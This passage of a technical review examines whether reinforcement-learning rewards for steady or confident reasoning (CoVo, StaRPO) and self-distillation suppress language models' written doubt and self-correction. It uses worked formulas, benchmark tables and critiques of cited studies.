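CoVo needs no answer key. The model writes sixteen solutions to each question, and the program cuts each one into steps and lists the different final answers. At every point between steps, it measures how probable each of those answers would be if the model had to answer right there. The favored answer is the one whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. For a solution with T such points, numbered from 0 to T − 1, the program computes

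$$\text{Con} = \frac{\text{number of points that favor the solution's own answer}}{T}$$

$$\text{Vol} = \frac{\text{number of the last point that favors another answer}}{T}$$

Vol, for volatility, is zero if no point favors another answer. The simplest version of the reward is Con − Vol.

Suppose a solution to the box problem has ten points. The first eight favor the answer from the shortest diagonal, and the last two favor the correct answer. Con is 0.2. The last deviation comes at point 7, counting from 0, so Vol is 0.7 and the reward is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. A solution that favors the shortest diagonal throughout has a Con of 1 and a Vol of 0, so its reward is 1.

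CoVo then gives each solution the average score of all solutions with the same final answer. The corrected solution therefore gets the same reward as direct solutions that reach its answer, but it lowers the reward for all of them. Point 0 is the bare question, before any reasoning, so a solution can earn the full score only if its final answer is the model's first guess. If that guess is the shortest diagonal, three solutions that pursue the longest diagonal from the first step score 0.9 each. Together with the corrected one they average 0.55, while the wrong solutions that keep to the shortest diagonal throughout still get 1.

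For their main results, CoVo's developers used a version that treats each solution as an arrow of length Con at an angle of Vol radians. The reward for the G solutions that share an answer is

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i\,(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i)\right\|$$

The length of a single arrow doesn't depend on its angle, so for an answer that only one solution reaches, volatility drops out and the reward is simply Con:

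| Single solution with ten points | Con − Vol | Vector version |
|---|---|---|
| Favors its final answer throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Favors another answer at point 8 only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Switches to its final answer for the last two points | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The vector version penalizes a brief late doubt much less if it changes nothing, but it still scores a late correction far below a mistake the model never wavers from. When there are several solutions, their volatility affects the reward only if it differs between them, so there is again no penalty for volatility if all of them switch equally late. The developers prove that the reward falls as a solution becomes more volatile, but they assume that the added volatility moves the solution away from the rest of its group.

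Both versions penalize a silent change of answer as much as an announced one, and neither penalizes words of doubt. A model can therefore write "wait, let me check" after every line without penalty, as long as it keeps favoring the same answer. Most written doubts concern reasoning that is already correct, so many of them would probably go unpenalized.

CoVo also adds a curiosity bonus, which rewards steps the model considered improbable, less a term that grows as its token probabilities move away from uniform. This could protect an unlikely "wait" or an unusual method. (The pseudocode in the appendix lacks the minus sign in front of the log-probability and would reward predictable steps instead, but this is probably a misprint.)

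### Moving in a straight line

StaRPO represents each reasoning step by a vector hₖ, the average of the model's internal activations over the tokens in that step. The change from one step to the next is Δhₖ = hₖ − hₖ₋₁. One reward is the average cosine between successive changes, which is 1 if the path keeps its direction and −1 if it reverses at every step:

$$r_{\text{cos}} = \text{mean}_k\ \cos(\Delta h_k,\ \Delta h_{k-1})$$

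The other is path efficiency, the distance between the first and last steps divided by the length of the path between them:

$$r_{\text{path}} = \frac{\|h_K - h_1\|}{\sum_{k=2}^{K}\|h_k - h_{k-1}\|}$$

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Let a corrected solution follow the path (0,0), (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (0,2). It sets off in one direction, returns to the start and leaves in another. The three cosines are −1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0. The path is 4 units long and ends 2 units from where it began, so its efficiency is 0.5. A straight path scores 1 on both measures, even if it leads to a wrong answer. (The printed formula divides the cosines by K − 1 although there are only K − 2 of them. The figures here use a true average.)

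The StaRPO paper doesn't report the weights on the terms it adds to the correctness reward. If both weights were 0.2, the corrected right solution would get 1.1 and the straight but wrong one 0.4. With equal weights, the wrong solution would score higher only if each weight exceeded two-thirds. The correctness reward therefore offers corrected solutions real protection when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

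When all the answers in a group are right, StaRPO favors straight solutions over corrected ones. If three are straight and one is corrected, each straight solution gets an advantage of +0.58 and the corrected one gets −1.73, however small the weights on steadiness are. The entropy penalty in *PEAR* has the same effect. In a group of four wrong answers, three equally winding and one straight, the straight one gets +1.73. *StaRPO* presents it as a benefit that the method can still distinguish between solutions whose outcomes are equally good or bad.

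It is also unclear how they treated extreme values. They describe moderately positive cosines as healthy and very high ones as a sign of repetition, and they used the first 100 solutions on each benchmark to define abnormal ranges. But the reward formula has no threshold, and the reward keeps rising until the path is perfectly straight.

The paper's error analysis suggests that this is a problem. A model played the Game of 24, where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-4o-mini labeled its mistakes. Unusually high cosines were significantly associated with all three types of error (drifting off target, skipping steps and repetition), and unusually low cosines with only the first two. The analysis gives significance levels but not effect sizes. Still, if training followed the printed formula, it pushed the model toward paths that the paper links to errors.

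Rewards for steady reasoning need not favor sticking with a mistake. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards similar internal states only among correct solutions, and only at one position in the text. If that position comes after a correction, the earlier mistake need not lower the solution's reward.

### Whether a bend in the path is a change of mind

StaRPO would penalize backtracking only if backtracking in the text produced a reversal in the model's activations, and such reversals can easily arise without backtracking. Suppose the vectors for the steps are scattered at random around a common center, as they might be if each step deals with a different part of the same problem. Two consecutive changes share the vector for the step between them, which is added in the first change and subtracted in the second. In a space with many dimensions, this makes the average cosine between consecutive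 changes about −0.5, even though the model has retracted nothing.

Measurements show that reversals are ordinary. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracked models through multi-turn tasks and found that, for most combinations of task and model, the typical update partly reversed the previous one. Sharp changes of direction can also be part of normal progress. In *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026), they often coincided with a move from one phase of a solution to another, such as from restating the problem to deriving the result.

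Another problem is that path efficiency falls as the number of steps grows. In the random example, it is about 1/(K − 1), or 0.11 for ten steps and 0.03 for thirty. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, computed the same ratio from the activations of six reasoning models and matching models without reasoning training. On programming problems, the reasoning models' paths looked much less direct when the problem was harder, with a median rank correlation of −0.73. After correcting for length, they found a correlation of +0.41, meaning that paths tended to be more direct on harder problems. StaRPO's formula does not correct for length, so part of its reward may penalize long answers. This would discourage checking, whether or not the check changed anything.

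Gjølbye and colleagues also used three language models to label each sentence of the text. In four of the six reasoning models, the tendency toward more direct paths on harder problems was correlated with more changes of strategy and more expressed uncertainty. The correlation was weaker or different in the other two models, and it doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that a model can doubt itself and change its approach without following a less direct path. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise treats direction consistency as a description of geometry, not of reasoning quality, because good reasoning may involve revision.

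CoVo's measure is easier to interpret than StaRPO's. If the favored answer changes from wrong to right and stays right, the model has corrected itself, whatever words it used. The pressure against late correction therefore follows more directly from CoVo's formula than from StaRPO's.

### Correct solutions are steadier on average

The case for these rewards is that most wrong solutions are not steady. CoVo's developers measured both quantities on several benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 82 percent of points in correct solutions favored the final answer, compared with 24 percent in incorrect ones. On MATH-500, the average volatility was 0.27 for correct solutions and 0.82 for incorrect ones. A typical wrong solution thus wavers until late, so a reward for steadiness would usually select the right answer.

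Other kinds of measurement also link steadier reasoning to success. In *Geometry of Divergence*, failed runs reversed direction more often than successful ones. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) tracked which parts of an image models relied on. In all four models, the paths of successful chains were 40 to 50 percent less winding than those of failed chains, but they were also about half as long, so length may explain some of the difference.

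Repeated reversals can also be a sign that a model is going in circles. *GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same quantities as StaRPO to decide when to interrupt a model, without training it. It stops the reasoning early if the model's confidence in a trial answer is high enough. Later on, it stops the reasoning if there have been at least eight reversals and path efficiency is 0.14 or lower. Across two models and five benchmarks, this halved the output, and average accuracy was 80.6 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for uninterrupted reasoning.

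The effect of stopping early varied by task. On grade-school mathematics, early stops corrected 29.8 percent of the answers that one model otherwise got wrong and spoiled 0.94 percent of those it otherwise got right. These are roughly equal numbers of problems, because the model was right about 97 percent of the time. On a test of calling software tools, early stops corrected 9.6 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.2 percent of the right ones, which came to nearly twice as many answers spoiled as corrected. These figures combine both kinds of stop, so they don't isolate the effect of cutting off a path with many reversals.

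CoVo's averages also don't separate the questions where correction matters most from the rest. On many benchmark questions, the model's first guess is presumably right, so a solution that sticks to it is both steady and correct. But on a question like the box problem, where the obvious approach is wrong, rewarding steadiness favors the mistake. CoVo's developers prove that training converges toward better answers, but the proof assumes that the reward ranks a good answer highest and rarely mis-scores a wrong one.

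*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, and found that they were more accurate when they changed course. In 32 percent of cases, a model favored one answer for at least three steps in a row, later favored another for at least three, and ended with the second. Accuracy was 34 percent higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72 percent of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, so the models seem to have moved away from a superficial match. CoVo would give many of these switches low scores. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025), which also studied reasoning in vectors, found that correct chains were less smooth from step to step than incorrect ones, but only in one subset of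 its data.

### What happened to the trained models

Both methods raised accuracy. The table shows the results on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics:

| Method | Model | Before | GRPO with an answer key | Stability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVo | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0% | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| CoVo | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 67.4% | 68.2% |
| CoVo | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
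| StaRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 47.7% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| StaRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.6% | 74.2% | 77.5% |

CoVo roughly matched training with an answer key but did only slightly better than majority voting, which brought the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 67.8 percent. StaRPO beat plain GRPO with both models. Its starting score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 23 points below CoVo's. The two teams may have used different problems, but a gap that large suggests that StaRPO's untrained model was also losing points to formatting or unfinished answers. The low starting score matters less for the comparison with GRPO, which started from the same score.

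Averaged over four benchmarks, 57.4 percent of the larger model's solutions had no detected logical error after StaRPO training, compared with 53.1 percent after GRPO. This is the closest either team came to measuring the quality of the reasoning, but it can't show whether self-correction survived. A solution that contains a mistake and its correction could count as flawed by this measure, so the score might rise because the model made fewer mistakes or because it stopped correcting them openly.

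CoVo made its model more certain of each word, but less so than GRPO did. On MATH problems, CoVo lowered the token entropy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 0.150 to 0.082, while GRPO lowered it to 0.033. CoVo's curiosity bonus may have helped keep entropy higher, but the developers give no entropy figures for training without it. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy on MATH-500 only slightly, from 68.2 to 68.0 percent.

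One printed solution shows that backtracking can still occur. The task gives three corners of a parallelogram and asks for the fourth, whose x-coordinate must be greater than 7. The model, presumably one trained with CoVo, first gets x = 6, which violates this condition, then switches to another method and gets the right corner, (8, 9). This correction is reactive because an explicit contradiction prompted it. A single example can't show whether reactive corrections became rarer, or what happened to proactive correction, which a reward for favoring the same answer throughout seems more likely to suppress.

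Neither team counted backtracking before and after training, and no other study seems to have done so for a stability reward. All the models in the table were ordinary instruction-tuned models with at most 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that at least one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rarely wrote words that signal reconsideration even before training. The effect on a model that often backtracks remains untested.

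The measurement would not be difficult. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to extract every passage in which a solution revises or abandons an earlier hypothesis. CoVo's developers wouldn't need a judge, because their program already records which answer the model favors at every point. They could count the changes from wrong to right.

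## Training that removes or penalizes expressions of doubt

In their paper on self-distillation, Kim and colleagues penalized written doubt directly, whereas rewards for low entropy, confidence or steadiness affect it only indirectly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO but capped the advantage of their ten doubt words at −0.5, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate.

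Doubt words in wrong answers often already have a lower advantage, so the penalty mainly affects doubt in correct answers. It also has an effect when every answer in a group is correct, where plain GRPO would change nothing.

Under an entropy penalty, a model can keep expressing doubt if doing so improves accuracy enough. Here no improvement is enough, because the advantage of a listed doubt word is always negative. Unlisted synonyms such as "hold on" still get full credit in a right answer, so training may lead the model to reword its doubts instead of dropping them. Kim and colleagues suggest that such gaps in the word list may explain why accuracy fell less than in their self-distillation experiments.

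The paper presents the result as causal evidence that suppressing doubt lowers accuracy, and a deliberate intervention supports that claim better than a correlation would. However, the penalty lowers the probability of words that make up roughly 14 of every thousand tokens, whether or not they helped, and this might reduce accuracy whatever the words were. Penalizing ten equally common words unrelated to doubt, such as "so" and "then", would have tested this. The experiment measured accuracy and length, but not how often the model fixed its mistakes.

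### Fine-tuning on solutions without doubt

Supervised fine-tuning produced a much larger loss. Kim and colleagues had the same model write two sets of 800 correct solutions. For one set it saw only the problems, and its solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens. For the other it also saw a correct solution to each problem, and it wrote about 2,000 tokens with very little doubt. They then fine-tuned the model on each set separately:

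| Benchmark | Before | After ordinary solutions | After solutions with little doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the drop from 54.8 to 51.0 percent is about one problem, and the drop from 54.8 to 20.2 percent is about ten. All 1,600 training solutions were correct, so the model must have learned something harmful from how the shorter ones were written.

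The missing doubt is only one possible explanation. Another is that a model that imitates text written with the solution in view learns to state the key idea without having found it. One of the problems asks for the number of ways to place eight rooks on a nine-by-nine board so that none attacks another and all stand on the same color. Working alone, the model considered inclusion–exclusion and several other ideas before it found that the white squares split into two independent blocks. Given a solution, it stated the split almost at once. A model trained to imitate the second response has no solution to consult on a new problem, and it may state a wrong idea just as readily.

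In their companion paper, Kim and colleagues avoided this difficulty. They told five models to proceed without expressing uncertainty or doubt, showed them no solutions, and fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct answers. The table gives the number of 2024 AIME problems that each model solved in a single attempt:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
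| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24 | 13 |

All five models got worse, but it is hard to say by how much. The largest model's drop, from 80.0 to 43.3 percent, may partly reflect a difference in sampling temperature. Kim and colleagues tested the models at two temperatures before training and used the better score. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 24 problems at a temperature of 0.7 but only 15 at zero. Kim and colleagues don't state the temperature for the models trained without expressions of doubt. If it was zero, the drop at the same temperature would be two problems instead of eleven.

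Another problem is that the base models had hardly any self-correction to lose. In 4,800 answers by Qwen3-8B-Base, a GPT-5 judge found only 22 in which the model corrected an error and reached the right answer. The model's drop from five problems to one must come from something else, whether chance or a side effect of the fine-tuning. A comparison with fine-tuning on each model's ordinary solutions would have helped.

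In the companion paper, however, Kim and colleagues measured correction itself. Before the fine-tuning, about 5 percent of the smaller DeepSeek model's answers and 4 percent of the larger one's contained a successful correction that started from doubt alone (assuming 4,800 answers from each). Afterward, the rate fell into the range of models without reasoning training, which is close to zero. The judge looked for corrections only in answers that ended up right, so a less accurate model would have a lower rate. But losing up to half of the right answers would at most halve the rate, so the drop to near zero is fairly good evidence that training can remove proactive correction.

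Kim and colleagues also tried adding doubt by fine-tuning several models on LIMO, a set of 800 solutions by stronger reasoning models in which "wait" appears 77 times per solution on average. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base improved, solving up to 2.6 times as many AIME problems as before. Because 800 examples can't teach a model much mathematics, Kim and colleagues conclude that models quickly pick up the habit of expressing doubt. But the LIMO solutions also differ from the models' own in length and reasoning quality, and either could explain the gains. Copying doubt from a stronger model helps only some models. Others of similar size and starting accuracy, which had assigned very low probabilities to words such as "wait" before fine-tuning, got substantially worse after training on the same data.

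### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

Self-distillation removes doubt without anyone asking for it. The model plays both student and teacher. As the student, it sees only the problem and writes an answer. As the teacher, it sees the problem, a correct solution and the student's text so far, and it computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by minimizing

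$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where x is the problem, c the solution and y the student's text. *One Symptom, Three Levers (2026)*, a critical review of the method, describes the teacher as no stronger than the student, only better informed. The attraction is that every token gets its own feedback, while GRPO gives a whole answer a single score.

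Someone who has read the solution has little to doubt, and the same goes for the teacher. If the student writes "wait" 20 percent of the time at some point and the teacher would write it 2 percent of the time, training pushes the student toward 2 percent, although the student has no solution to justify the confidence. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of such hints on 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B found fairly hard:

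| What the model saw besides the problem | Right answers | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

They then trained the same model with SDPO, a form of self-distillation, using full solutions as hints. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40 percent, presumably from 55 percent to the low thirties, and its AMC score fell by about 15 percent. AIME accuracy fell by 12 percent for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and by 46 percent for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Scores fell less when the hints left out the chain of thought. The DeepSeek model's token entropy dropped from 0.378 to 0.248, so it had become more certain of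 its next words as well as less likely to voice doubt. Scores fell further when the teacher was updated along with the student, even slowly, a setup in which the teacher grows more confident as the student does.

A separate team, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern with more careful statistics in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained each of five reasoning models three times on 15,000 problems and tested them on two years of the AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition. All fifteen runs ended below the starting score. In the main runs, the losses ranged from 0.8 points for an OLMo model to 6.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Chance could explain the OLMo loss but not the losses of the four Qwen models.

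Their most useful comparison replaced the self-teacher with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and varied only whether it saw the solution:

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Larger teacher, problem only | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| Larger teacher, problem and solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |

Giving the teacher the solution lowered the student's score by 4.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 6.5), and the student used "wait" about a third less. Both runs used the same student, training problems and length limit, so the solution must have caused the drop in score. It may have done so by discouraging doubt, but it also changes how the teacher grades every other token.

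Such a teacher can assign a low probability to "wait" after a mistake, even when it has information showing that the student is on the wrong track. Kaur and colleagues give an example from an answer about a circle tangent to two others, which ended up wrong. The teacher gave the "wait" in "but wait" a probability about 144 times lower than the student did, and favored a continuation that dismissed the objection. In another answer, which ended up right, it rated a "but" more than 300,000 times less probable than the student did. These are selected examples. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the teacher's token-level feedback was unstable and did not predict later accuracy, so they warn against reading too much into such scores.

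Kim and colleagues give an example in which a self-distilled model seems to have settled on an answer too early. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers read across add up to 999 and the numbers read down add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. Testing one of those grids would have exposed the mistake. For example, with zeros on top and nines below, the numbers read down add up to 27. The GRPO-trained model found the right answer, 45, and checked it several times. But it found the condition that the self-distilled model had missed by subtracting one equation from another, an ordinary step that wasn't prompted by doubt, and its later checks only confirmed the result.

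If the accuracy loss came simply from too few doubt words, adding some back should help. When Kim and colleagues told the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible, its doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, still far below 182.5. The trained student did slightly better but remained well below its starting accuracy. The increase may have been too small, or the student may learn nothing about when to doubt from a teacher that acts unsure while looking at the solution.

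*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) reverses the self-distillation signal, so that training moves the student away from the informed teacher's predictions. On HMMT 2025, Qwen3-8B trained this way reached GRPO's best score in about a fifth of the steps and finished 15 points higher, a difference of four or five problems out of 30. Ordinary self-distillation did worse than GRPO. The reversal raises the probability of every token that the informed teacher rates as less likely than the student does, including doubt words, so the gain is consistent with doubt being important but doesn't isolate its effect.

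Self-distillation can also work in mathematics. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), which introduced the version that Kaur and colleagues tested, reports gains on several benchmarks with four to eight times fewer tokens than GRPO. According to Kim and colleagues, its student answered with thinking mode off while its teacher had thinking mode on, so the teacher probably expressed more doubt than the student. When they ran this setup on Qwen3-1.7B, answers grew longer and accuracy rose at first, then declined. With thinking mode on for both student and teacher, accuracy declined from the start. Kaur and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy, at 59.0 percent compared with 59.1, when they turned thinking off for training and back on for the test. Li and colleagues conclude that self-distillation improves reasoning only under narrow conditions.

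### Better results with fewer doubts

Outside mathematics, self-distillation has improved accuracy while reducing expressions of doubt. Kim and colleagues report that the developers of SDPO, a self-distillation method, used it to outperform GRPO on science questions, tool use and programming, with much shorter answers and fewer doubt words. Removing doubt therefore does not always harm a model.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, meaning how varied the training problems are and how far the test problems differ from them. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. The programming set has 131 problems, and the developers used all of them for both training and testing, though the tests included hidden cases. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied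 problems, and none of the test problems come from it. A model that has practiced one type of question hundreds of times presumably has less need to check whether its method is right.

To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics questions. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly scored well on the training questions and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shortening began to hurt the training score compared with GRPO, as the explanation predicts. On new problems from AIME and MATH500, self-distillation lowered accuracy, especially when there were few training questions. Training on a narrow set of questions had made expressions of doubt unnecessary only for those questions. A developer who tests a model on the same kind of task it trained on could easily miss this loss.

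The experiment used only mathematics questions, and varying their number also changed how often the model repeated each one, so it can't establish that coverage explains the difference between mathematics and chemistry. The type of hint may also matter. Kaur and colleagues point out that SDPO can show the teacher error messages instead of a finished solution, and these indicate that something went wrong without giving the answer.

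Their own results with narrow training are less alarming. They trained four models on 15,000 Countdown puzzles, all of one type, and all four improved on new puzzles. On the three mathematics competitions, the average changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.8 points for the OLMo reasoning model. So narrow self-distillation need not damage performance on other tasks, at least when the model sees thousands of different puzzles instead of a few repeated ones.

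Even in Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments the effect depended on difficulty. Self-distillation raised the AMC score of Qwen3-8B without thinking from 67 to 73 percent while roughly halving its answers, and lowered its AIME score from 25 to 23 percent, which is less than one problem. (They also give GRPO a gain of about 36 points on AMC. That is impossible from a start of 67 percent, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

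### Shortening the reasoning instead

A length penalty mostly penalizes the text that follows an expression of doubt, not the expression itself. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.2 points per 10,000 tokens. A 500-token check then loses 0.01 points, so it increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. Training can therefore keep useful checks while removing empty ones. Useful checks are less protected when all the answers in a group are correct, because GRPO then magnifies small differences in length, as it does with an entropy penalty.

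Developers have used various methods to shorten reasoning considerably without losing accuracy. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation with a teacher that was given an instruction to be concise but no answers. Their method, OPSDC, doesn't set a length limit or estimate difficulty. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 57 to 59 percent while maintaining accuracy, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) notes that it did so without entropy collapse.

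OPSDC resembles the self-distillation that hurt accuracy, but its teacher has no information that the student lacks. A concise teacher very likely drops many doubt words too. The results suggest that a model can lose much of its written doubt without losing accuracy if the teacher could have solved the problem without expressing that doubt. However, MATH-500 is a fairly easy benchmark, and models that solve more than 90 percent of it have little to gain from most of their checks.

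Hard problems may need different treatment. Kim and colleagues describe CEEH, a method from Luo and colleagues' 2026 paper *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*. The method adds an entropy term that depends on problem difficulty. As the title suggests, it aims to shorten reasoning on easy problems while keeping entropy from collapsing on hard ones. This would address the risk that training on easy problems teaches a model to stop expressing doubt on all problems.

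### How much of the loss comes from missing doubt

Length is the most obvious rival explanation, because nearly every method that removed doubt also shortened the reasoning. Kaur and colleagues found that self-distilled models did as well as or better than the originals when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse mainly at limits of 32,000 tokens or more, where the original models kept reasoning and the trained ones stopped early. Average length fell by 21 percent, from 19,395 to 15,391 tokens. Per thousand tokens, verification words fell by 17 percent, hedging words by 4 percent and backtracking words by only 2 percent, so most of the decline in backtracking words came from the shorter text.

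Yet shorter text alone doesn't explain the damage, since OPSDC removed a much larger share of the tokens without similar harm, though on easier problems. The short training limit alone doesn't explain it either, because Kaur and colleagues cut off all training answers at 4,096 tokens, but the student trained by the larger teacher that saw no solution kept roughly its original length and did not lose accuracy. The damage probably depends on which parts of the reasoning disappear, and a model that stops early on a hard problem loses checks as well as unnecessary text.

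The trained models still varied their answers between attempts. Across 16 attempts, the student whose larger teacher saw the solution gave 6.7 different answers per problem, compared with 6.0 for the student whose teacher did not. The two solved 61 and 62 of the 90 problems at least once, respectively. The models could still be committing prematurely to their first idea within each attempt, if that idea varies between attempts, but they did not show the loss of alternatives that a fall in pass@k would indicate.

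All these counts are less certain because they rely on word lists. Kim and colleagues checked their list by having GPT-5 extract expressions of doubt from 9,600 answers by eight models. Their ten words covered 75 to 93 percent of the most common expressions, so the list misses little, but this check doesn't measure how often the words actually express doubt. "Check" may introduce a routine substitution, and "likely" may describe a probability in the problem. When GPT-5.4 counted whole expressions of uncertainty instead, it found 21.4 per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation. The fall after self-distillation is therefore real. However, the model had written about 180 doubt words per answer on the fairly hard problems. Many of those words probably didn't express doubt, even if those problems prompted more of it and one expression can contain several of the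 words.

To test the importance of the listed words in another way, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger teacher that saw no solution, but let the student learn only from doubt words or only from an equal number of random tokens. The student averaged 38.5 percent with doubt words and 38.6 percent with random tokens, so it learned no more from doubt words than from random ones. A more informative experiment would use a teacher that sees the solution and exempt the doubt words from its feedback. According to Kaur and colleagues, recent versions of the method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* do exempt such words, because training is unstable otherwise.

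The companion paper's counts give a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model could lose by no longer correcting its mistakes. In about 15 percent of the answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, again assuming 4,800 in total, the judge found a mistake that the model corrected on its way to the right answer. If all those corrections were necessary and training removed them all, accuracy would fall by 15 points. Fine-tuning on the solutions with little doubt lowered the same model's accuracy by about 27 points on the same four benchmarks, weighted by their number of problems. Unless the judge missed many corrections, at least 12 points of that drop must have another cause, such as the model learning to state ideas it had not worked out.

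## Whether written doubt leads to real correction in finished models

If written doubt rarely leads a model to correct itself, training it away does little harm. Researchers can test whether it does without retraining the model, by tracing what follows its doubts, adding doubts to reasoning that has none, or blocking the words that express them. The results look contradictory at first, because adding one doubtful remark can lead a model to fix a failed solution, yet some models do just as well when they can't write "wait".

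### How often doubt is justified

In the paper that contains the box problem, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to search correct answers for cases where the model took a wrong path, detected the problem and recovered. GPT-5 then classified each recovery as reactive if a visible error had prompted it and proactive otherwise.

| Model | Reactive corrections | Proactive corrections | Proactive share | Doubts that fell on wrong reasoning |
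|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 23 | 2 | 8.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35 | 9 | 20.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 475 | 256 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 471 | 209 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 | 23.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 | 22.2% | 15.8% |

The first three models, which have no special training in reasoning, each corrected themselves in less than 1 percent of their 4,800 answers. The four reasoning models did so hundreds of times.

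The last column comes from a separate check of 80 answers per reasoning model. Each answer contained a doubt that no visible error had prompted. GPT-5 read the answer up to that doubt and judged whether the reasoning was actually wrong at that point. On average, only 24.4 percent of the doubts were justified. With so few answers, each model's percentage could be off by about ten points.

A signal with this many false alarms can still help. Let q be the share of doubts that fall on wrong reasoning, r the chance that the check then repairs it, and s the chance that a check spoils reasoning that was right. Each doubt changes the expected number of right answers by

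$$q\,r - (1-q)\,s$$

With q at 0.244 and a made-up value of 0.3 for r, the first term is 0.073. Doubting then helps on balance as long as s, the share of correct chains it spoils, is below about one in ten. In mathematics s is probably small, because rechecking correct algebra usually confirms it. And when an error produces no contradiction, written doubt may be the only sign of it, even if an unreliable one.

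The drawback of checking is mostly longer output. At these rates, a model makes about four checks for each one that lands on a mistake, and about fourteen for each repair. If a check takes 200 tokens, one repair takes about 2,700 tokens.

These figures don't show whether the doubts helped overall. The counts cover only correct answers, so they leave out doubts that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Kim and colleagues also don't report how often the models were on a wrong path when they expressed no doubt. If that was 5 percent of the time, the doubts were good at detecting wrong paths, but if it was 24 percent, checks at fixed intervals would have worked as well.

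### Adding doubt to failed solutions

An experiment by Kim and colleagues tests more directly whether written doubt causes correction. They collected wrong answers from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, which rarely express doubt. They cut each answer after 20, 50, 80 or 90 percent of its length and had the model continue four times, either directly or after a short inserted remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" The remarks led the models to correct around 15 percent of the wrong answers. Remarks that only expressed doubt worked about as well as those that also suggested checking again.

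Only part of the 15 percent is due to the remark. Continuing without one also corrected some answers, because an early cut may come before the mistake. This helped less with later cuts, and almost never at 90 percent. The remarks lost less of their effect, so their advantage was clearest at late cuts, where the text was most likely to already contain the mistake.

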